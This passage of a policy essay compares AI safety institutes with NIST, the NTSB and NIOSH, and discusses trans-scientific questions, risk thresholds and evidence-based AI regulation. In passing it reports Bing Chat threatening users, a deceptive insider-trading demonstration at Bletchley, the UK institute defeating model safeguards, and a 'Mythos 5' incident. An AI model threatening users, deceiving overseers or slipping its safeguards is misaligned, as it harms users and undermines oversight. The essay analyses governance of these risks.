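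NIST made 30 recommendations in 2005, after a three-year investigation. The International Code Council had begun a dedicated study of them by that autumn, according to its *CTC Area of Study*. The first changes appeared in a 2007 supplement to the model code. The Council approved 23 more in September 2008, according to NIST's *Safer Buildings Are Goal of New Code Changes*, and another 17 in May 2010, as NIST announced at the time.

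A status table published by NIST (2011) sets each recommendation beside what came of it. These are some of the main ones.

| What NIST wanted | What the model code or NIST provided by August 2011 |
|---|---|
| Tall buildings that everyone can leave quickly | An extra stairway in buildings over 420 feet (128 metres), and permission to use specially protected lifts for evacuation |
| Fireproofing that stays on the steel | Nearly three times the bond strength in buildings of 75 to 420 feet, and seven times in taller ones |
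| Better access for firefighters | A protected lift in buildings over 120 feet, and radio coverage indoors |
| Exit routes that people can find | Glowing markings in buildings over 75 feet, including most existing ones |
| No progressive collapse, in which one failure spreads through a building | Stronger connections in some buildings, which NIST says are "not intended to prevent progressive collapse" |
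| Fires that burn out without causing a collapse | No code change, only a guide to best practice |

About half the recommendations led to some change in a model code, and roughly a third had no outcome listed. Specific fixes did best, because a committee can easily vote for an extra staircase, but engineers have to agree on design and testing methods before a code can require buildings to "prevent progressive collapse."

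NIST's table also overstates its influence a little. It includes an extra hour of fire resistance for very tall buildings, which the Council had approved in a 2004 supplement, before NIST finished its report. Some gains were temporary. The Council required stairs to be 50% wider in many new buildings with sprinklers, then allowed narrower ones again in buildings that also had a voice alarm system.

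It is harder to tell how much of this became local law. States and cities can adopt all, some or none of the code changes, as NIST acknowledged when it announced the first set. The only local law in the 2011 table is San Francisco's, which required a lift for firefighters in buildings over 200 feet. Other places would have adopted the changes at different times, as they moved to newer editions of the model code.

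### What the AI institutes have and lack

This table compares the older bodies with the AI institutes on five conditions that might help findings become rules.

| Condition | NIOSH on silica | NTSB | NIST on the towers | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2002 | No, except for open-weight models | No, except for open-weight models |
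| Publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by choice | Test results stopped in 2026 |
| A named recipient who must reply | OSHA, but with no deadline for a rule | Yes, the transportation secretary | No, though the Code Council chose to respond | No | No |
| A visible disaster | Not in the 1970s | Often | Yes | Serious incidents, but no mass-casualty disaster | Same as the UK institute |
| Agreed measures of harm | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only for some abilities, not for the resulting harm | Same as the UK institute |

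Three cases from one country can't show how much each condition matters. All three older bodies had access to evidence and published their findings, so those conditions can't explain why building codes changed so much faster than dust limits. But a body without access to evidence may have no findings to offer, and if it doesn't publish what it finds, nobody outside government may be able to press for action.

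Disasters seem to explain more of the difference. The collapse of the towers put pressure on everyone who wrote building codes, and the Los Angeles collision did the same for train control. Silica also caused a disaster in 1931, when several hundred workers died after digging a tunnel in West Virginia, but NIOSH was created only four decades later. By 1974 the dust was killing people one at a time, often years after they had breathed it in.

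The duty to reply probably matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the Board's habit of making specific recommendations. Many of these are modest and go to someone who can carry them out, which must raise the acceptance rate. The UK institute mostly reports what a model can do and leaves readers to work out who should respond. Its October 2026 paper on best practice is closer to a set of recommendations, but it is addressed to frontier developers in general, none of whom has to reply.

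A duty to reply would be the easiest condition for Britain to meet. Ministers could promise, without a statute, to answer each of the institute's recommendations publicly within 90 days. They already reply to parliamentary committees in roughly this way. The institute would then have to make recommendations as well as report findings. Such a promise would achieve much less in the United States while the centre's results remain unpublished.

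A right of access would need legislation, but NIST and the NTSB show that a body can have one without becoming a regulator. They also provide some evidence that legal powers need not end cooperation. Manufacturers' engineers routinely help with NTSB investigations, even though the NTSB can compel their employers to produce documents. One likely reason is that US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Limits on how a regulator could use information that AI developers volunteer might also encourage cooperation.

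### Where the comparison fails

AI should be easier to regulate than silica in one respect. OSHA had to write its rule to suit stonemasons, foundries and oil companies, which together had more than two million exposed workers. A law on frontier models would cover only a few companies, all with plenty of money and technical staff, so legislators would have less reason to worry that the typical firm could not comply.

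The pace of change is a much bigger problem. Silica did not become more dangerous between 1974 and 2016, so NIOSH's recommended limit was still useful when OSHA adopted it, though workers died because of the delay. Findings about AI models can go out of date within months. OSHA takes an average of 93 months to issue a standard, about two and a half times as long as either AI institute has existed. Even the two years between NIST's report and the first code changes would be slow, given that open-weight models now match closed ones in well under a year.

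AI testers also have to warn about harms that mostly have not happened. OSHA could estimate deaths from records of workers who had breathed known amounts of dust, and the NTSB investigates accidents that have already happened. Nobody can calculate the risk of people losing control of an AI system this way, because there are no past cases to count.

The NTSB's method suits the AI incidents that have occurred so far. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and the UK institute each published an investigation, much as the Board would after a near miss. Governments could make such investigations routine and require developers to hand over their logs. But the Board usually learns from accidents that leave the rest of the transport system intact. A government that waited for an equivalent accident with a much more capable AI system might not be able to contain the damage. It would therefore have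 to act on test results and expert judgement, before it had the kind of evidence that eventually persuaded OSHA and Congress to act.

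## What test findings cannot decide

Even if an institute could measure exactly how much a model helps attackers, ministers would still have to decide how much extra danger to accept, who should bear it, and what benefits would justify it. Expertise in testing models doesn't give anyone special authority on those questions.

### From a test result to a risk

Suppose government testers find that a new model raises an amateur's chance of breaking into a hospital network from 1% to 3%. Even if both figures are exactly right, someone still has to multiply the rise of two percentage points by the number of attempts to work out how many more break-ins will happen in a year.

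| Attempts a year | Expected break-ins without the model | Expected break-ins with it | Extra break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 50 without the model, 100 with it | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The test result is the same in all three rows, but the model adds one break-in every 50 years on average if there is one attempt a year, and one every year if there are 50. The last row allows for the possibility that more people will try once they hear that the model helps.

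The testers do not know how many people will try to use the model to break into hospital systems. Police and intelligence agencies may have a rough idea, but for a new kind of attack they would be guessing too. The test also does not measure the harm from a break-in, which could range from closing a clinic's booking system for a morning to shutting down intensive care across a region. It does not measure the value of releasing the model either, which might help hospital staff find and repair the same weaknesses before anyone attacks.

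In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be asked of science but science cannot answer them. Some would require an impractically large experiment. For example, a laboratory would need about eight billion mice to determine directly, with 95% confidence, whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit at the time, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Very rare disasters pose the same problem, since measuring the frequency of reactor accidents could mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Other trans-scientific questions concern human behaviour, which varies too much to predict reliably, or what is valuable, which no experiment can settle.

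The hospital example has all of these difficulties. The number of attempts depends on what particular criminals decide, and the chance of a regional disaster is too small to measure directly. Whether the model's benefits are worth the danger is a value judgment.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed up questions that science can never answer with ones it cannot answer yet. The correction is useful here because some questions about AI risk are of the second kind. In 2023 nobody had good figures on how much AI helps a novice with laboratory instructions, and the UK institute has since measured it. If companies and hospitals had to report attempted attacks, officials could also estimate the number of attempts much better. But a minister could not work out from better data how many cancelled operations are acceptable in return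 for faster medical research.

Weinberg also described how improving a technology until its risk is tiny can make such a dispute matter less. Engineers learned to build reactors that released a hundredth or less of the permitted radiation, and the argument about the limit became much less heated. AI developers could in principle do the same with safeguards, but they are a long way from it, given how reliably the UK institute has defeated safeguards.

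### Who bears the risk, and for what benefit

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, compares general-purpose models with medicines in *Safety first?* (2024). Medicine regulators reject a cancer drug if its benefits do not outweigh its harms, and they can judge this because they know roughly who will take the drug and how. But a hospital, a school and a fraudster can all use the same general-purpose model, so nobody can add up its benefits in advance.

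The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the UK institute to work with existing regulators to test AI products in particular settings. This suits a chatbot that advises patients, because a medical regulator can compare its mistakes with those of the service it replaces. It is less helpful for testing a model's general ability to break into networks. By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was also calling for a dedicated AI regulator that could set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

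Even a correct total of benefits and harms would not show who receives them. If a developer releases the model in the hospital example a month early, the developer and its customers get most of the gains, while the losses may fall on patients who have never used AI. A patient can accept a drug's risks for the sake of a cure, but these patients have not agreed to any risk and may get nothing in return.

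Company executives already make this choice for other people. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in an interview that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. No test result could refute Altman's position, and he may even be right about the overall balance. But his company profits from one side of that balance, which is a good reason for someone else to decide.

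Opinion polls do not settle the matter either. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and the building of data centres until there were safeguards. A legislator cannot work out from these figures whether to accept one extra break-in a year or one every 50 years.

### The choice of what to test

Values also affect which results exist, because institutes choose what to test. The UK and US institutes mostly test for risks from cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They do much less on discrimination, AI's effects on people's work, and the power AI gives to a few companies and governments.

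*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that supposedly objective risks result from "human choices about what to name, measure, and address". Officials who treat AI risk as a technical problem tend to look for technical fixes and think less about people's rights and who should compensate those who are harmed. *Under the radar?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, found that the people most likely to be affected by a model rarely help design the tests. Independent evaluators said their clients had never asked about involving these people.

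Some harms are also easier to measure than others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of social bias in language models. Researchers can easily spot an openly hostile statement about a group and train a model not to make it. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or qualities, which is much harder to detect. Effects on employment are even harder to measure, because they depend on what thousands of employers do after the model is released, which researchers cannot reproduce in a laboratory. In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute still cited the difficulty of measuring effects on society, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

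This is only partly convincing as a criticism of the institutes themselves, because they are not the only people who test models. A 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that most evaluations relevant to safety and ethics tested text for bias and for how models represent different groups. Government testers who concentrated on weapons were arguably filling a gap, and they could use secret information that universities do not have. The UK institute's work is also broader than its critics sometimes suggest. According to AISI, its research partnership with Google DeepMind covers AI's effects on economic activity and how models should behave in their social and emotional relationships with users.

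The more serious danger is that ministers come to treat what the institutes test as a complete list of AI risks. The clearest omission is concentrated power, because no test of a model can show whether its developer has too much influence over a government. A rule based on sound safety findings could even increase that influence if only the largest companies could afford to comply. A competition authority would have to study the market, and a legislature would have to consider the harms from models and from concentrated power together.

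Language that seems neutral can also narrow the subject. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises a panel of 40 experts for a definition of AI that avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. Someone drafting a law from that definition may look for faults in the model and forget to ask who decided to release it.

An institute can reduce this problem with little effort by stating in each report which harms it did not examine. Ministers could publish their reasons for choosing the harms it does examine. The choice would still be political, but members of Parliament could challenge it.

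### What testers can properly say

Weinberg thought that scientists' one crucial duty in these debates was to make clear where science ends. In *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2007) described four roles that experts can take. A "pure scientist" stays out of policy, a "science arbiter" answers factual questions from decision-makers, an "issue advocate" argues for a particular choice, and an "honest broker" sets out the range of choices and their likely consequences. Pielke respects open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their own preference as if the science required it.

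The right role depends on the problem. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. When a tornado is coming, nearly everyone wants the same thing, so a good forecast is almost enough to decide what to do. Disagreements about abortion are mostly about values, so another study is unlikely to change people's minds.

Findings about AI can involve both sorts of problem. A warning that models can now break into reasonably secure networks is like a tornado forecast for hospitals, which want to keep attackers out and mainly need to know how urgent the threat is. Deciding whether a developer may release such a model is more like a milder version of the abortion case, because people value safety, medical progress and commercial freedom differently.

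The UK institute has mostly acted as an arbiter. *Computer Weekly* noted that it took care not to present its December 2025 Trends Report as a set of policy recommendations. This keeps it out of political trouble but leaves ministers to find their own remedies. The institute could instead act as an honest broker and set out several options for the model in the hospital example:

- release it now;
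- delay it until the developer repairs its safeguards;
- give it to hospitals and security companies a month before everyone else;
- keep it off the market until a later review.

For each option, the testers could estimate how much it would reduce attackers' chances of success and say what they do not know. Other officials would have to add estimates of the costs and the effects on patients. Pielke thinks committees do this better than individuals, because even an honest expert has blind spots. A British committee would also need some members who do not depend on developers for access to models.

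Testers could slip into stealth advocacy even if everything they say is true. A dramatic demonstration, like the insider-trading one at Bletchley, can make one policy seem obvious before anyone has discussed the alternatives. Politicians can also present a value judgement as a scientific finding. A minister who says the science shows that a model is acceptable is making such a judgement and shifting the blame for it to the testers.

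### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the testers in the hospital example do not know the true success rates. They have 300 volunteers attack a practice network with the model's help and another 300 attack it without. The model raises the true success rate from 1% to 3%, but chance could hide this effect, because those rates would produce on average only nine successes with the model and three without it.

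Testers have to decide in advance how big a difference will make them raise the alarm. A strict standard might allow a false alarm only 5% of the time when a model makes no difference. With a study of this size, they would miss the real danger roughly 45% of the time. If they accepted false alarms 20% of the time, they would miss it only about 18% of the time.

| Standard | False alarm if the model gives no help | Danger missed if the model triples the success rate |
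|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | About 45% |
| Looser | 20% | About 18% |

Statistics can produce both rows of this table, but cannot determine which one to choose. A false alarm might needlessly delay the developer by a month and deprive its customers of a useful product, while a missed danger might kill patients. The 5% convention suits scientific journals, where a false discovery wastes other researchers' time, but a hospital regulator has no particular reason to adopt it.

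A larger study would reduce both errors, but it would take more time and money and may be impossible. Weinberg calculated that lowering the confidence level from 95% to 60% would reduce the number of mice his experiment needed from eight billion to 195 million, which is still far too many to be practical. At some point a government has to choose which error it would rather risk.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

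People disagree about what to do about AI risks before there is enough evidence. The argument became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed an AI safety bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom said policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers wanted "highly committal" policy.

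Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. AI companies have much of the evidence and little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A government that refuses to require disclosure until it has more evidence may therefore wait a long time.

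They also warn against relying on a good record. The Challenger space shuttle flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers to discount warnings. A spacecraft with a 10% chance of failing on each flight has a 39% chance of completing nine in a row.

They argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

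The comparison with tobacco is fair as a warning about motives, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is equally strong. By 1965 researchers had records of many smokers who had died, and the industry was disputing what those records meant. No such records exist for the worst AI harms. AI companies are also behaving differently, since the heads of some leading developers have publicly warned of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business interests that were not disclosed in it. Readers should know this, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

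The most useful part of their paper is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food companies. Process rules limit how developers go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

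Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They judged that, as of February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the UK had adopted one by setting up an institute.

Paperwork requirements might lead to restrictions, as developers may object, but only if the information they produced persuaded legislators to act. It would be strange for a democracy to forgo information because its legislators might use it. A better objection is that outside assessments take staff time and can delay a launch, so legislators should probably limit the heavier duties to the few developers with the resources to meet them.

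In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help generate evidence. Their position is much closer to that of Casper's group than the 2024 quarrel suggests. Bommasani was also a lead author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53. Most of that law is process regulation in Casper's terms. Newsom signed it after vetoing the earlier bill for lack of evidence.

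So there is a fairly good case for requiring tests and disclosure now, and both groups could accept it. They would disagree again when a test produced a worrying but uncertain result. A developer can publish a thorough report on a dangerous open-weight model and release the model the same day. To prevent the release, a government would need a substantive rule, probably before it had the evidence that the more cautious side of the debate wants.

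### Thresholds set in advance

The best way to handle all these limits is to divide the work between legislators and testers. Legislators decide in advance what level of danger triggers which duty, and testers report when a model reaches that level. Testers then do not judge what risk is acceptable, and legislators must set the threshold before they know whose model it will affect. Araujo and colleagues see this as part of the appeal of evaluations, whose results can lead to "predefined actions".

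Nine of the company safety policies that METR compared in 2025 already contained capability thresholds. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions, and without a published record of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was justified.

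A legislature could do better by first deciding how much harm is acceptable. In the invented hospital example, Parliament might tolerate at most one extra break-in every ten years from any one model, or 0.1 a year. Officials would then divide 0.1 by the estimated number of attempts per year to get the number of extra break-ins allowed per attempt.

| Officials' estimate of attempts a year | Largest acceptable rise in the success rate | Does the model, with its rise of 2 points, cross the threshold? |
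|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percentage points | No |
| 5 | 2 percentage points | It is exactly at the threshold |
| 50 | 0.2 percentage points | Yes, by a factor of ten |

If the number of attempts is 50, the law might require the developer to repair its safeguards and let the testers try again before release. Everyone would know this months before a launch, so the developer could plan for it and a minister would not have to improvise a response in the final week. The rule could also be in force before any model had the ability.

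Public thresholds also make the value judgement visible. A voter who thinks a limit of one extra break-in in ten years is too lax or too strict can tell a member of Parliament. The public cannot discuss the threshold that American officials set under the June 2026 order, because it is classified.

### What the thresholds leave to politics

Parliament would still have to pick the 0.1, and no calculation in the example shows that it is better than 0.01 or 1. Someone would also have to decide whose estimate of the attempts to use. The answer depends heavily on that estimate, so developers would lobby for a low one and safety campaigners for a high one.

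Turning an acceptable level of harm into a test is also hard. One researcher told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even if society agreed on an amount of risk, "I'm not sure how we would do it". One difficulty is that detecting a small increase in harm takes a very large sample, as in Weinberg's mouse example. In the hospital example, testers would need about 600 volunteers in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the rise. To detect a rise of only 0.2 points, they would need about 34,000 in each group.

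Legislators would therefore have to use something easier to measure, such as whether a model can complete a certain simulated attack. Such a threshold is clearer but less closely tied to how many hospitals attackers will actually break into. Thresholds for light duties, such as registration, can be even cruder. Casper and colleagues defend basing them on computing power, because a mistake only means that a company fills in some unnecessary forms. The same mistake would be much harder to defend if the rule banned the model.

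A threshold also covers only dangers that someone has thought of. The reviewers of the companies' frameworks found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. If a legislature copied that weakness into law, a developer whose model passed every listed test might claim that the government had found it safe. To prevent this, the law would need a general duty to deal with serious dangers not on the list.

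The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) suggests using evidence from incidents to refine limits after governments have set them. If hospitals reported 200 attempts in the first year when officials had assumed 50, the acceptable rise in the example would fall from 0.2 points to 0.05. A regulator could make that correction without a new parliamentary debate, because it follows from the harm Parliament had agreed to tolerate. A decision to change the tolerated harm itself should go back to elected politicians.

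Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the public a more direct part in that choice through a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Ordinary people who spent several weeks hearing from testers, doctors and developers might well give a more considered answer than a poll can. But a worldwide assembly would have no power to enforce its limit, and people in countries with few hospitals might reasonably want a different limit from people in countries with many. A national assembly that advised Parliament before it set or revised a threshold would be easier to organise, and its members could see whether Parliament had listened.
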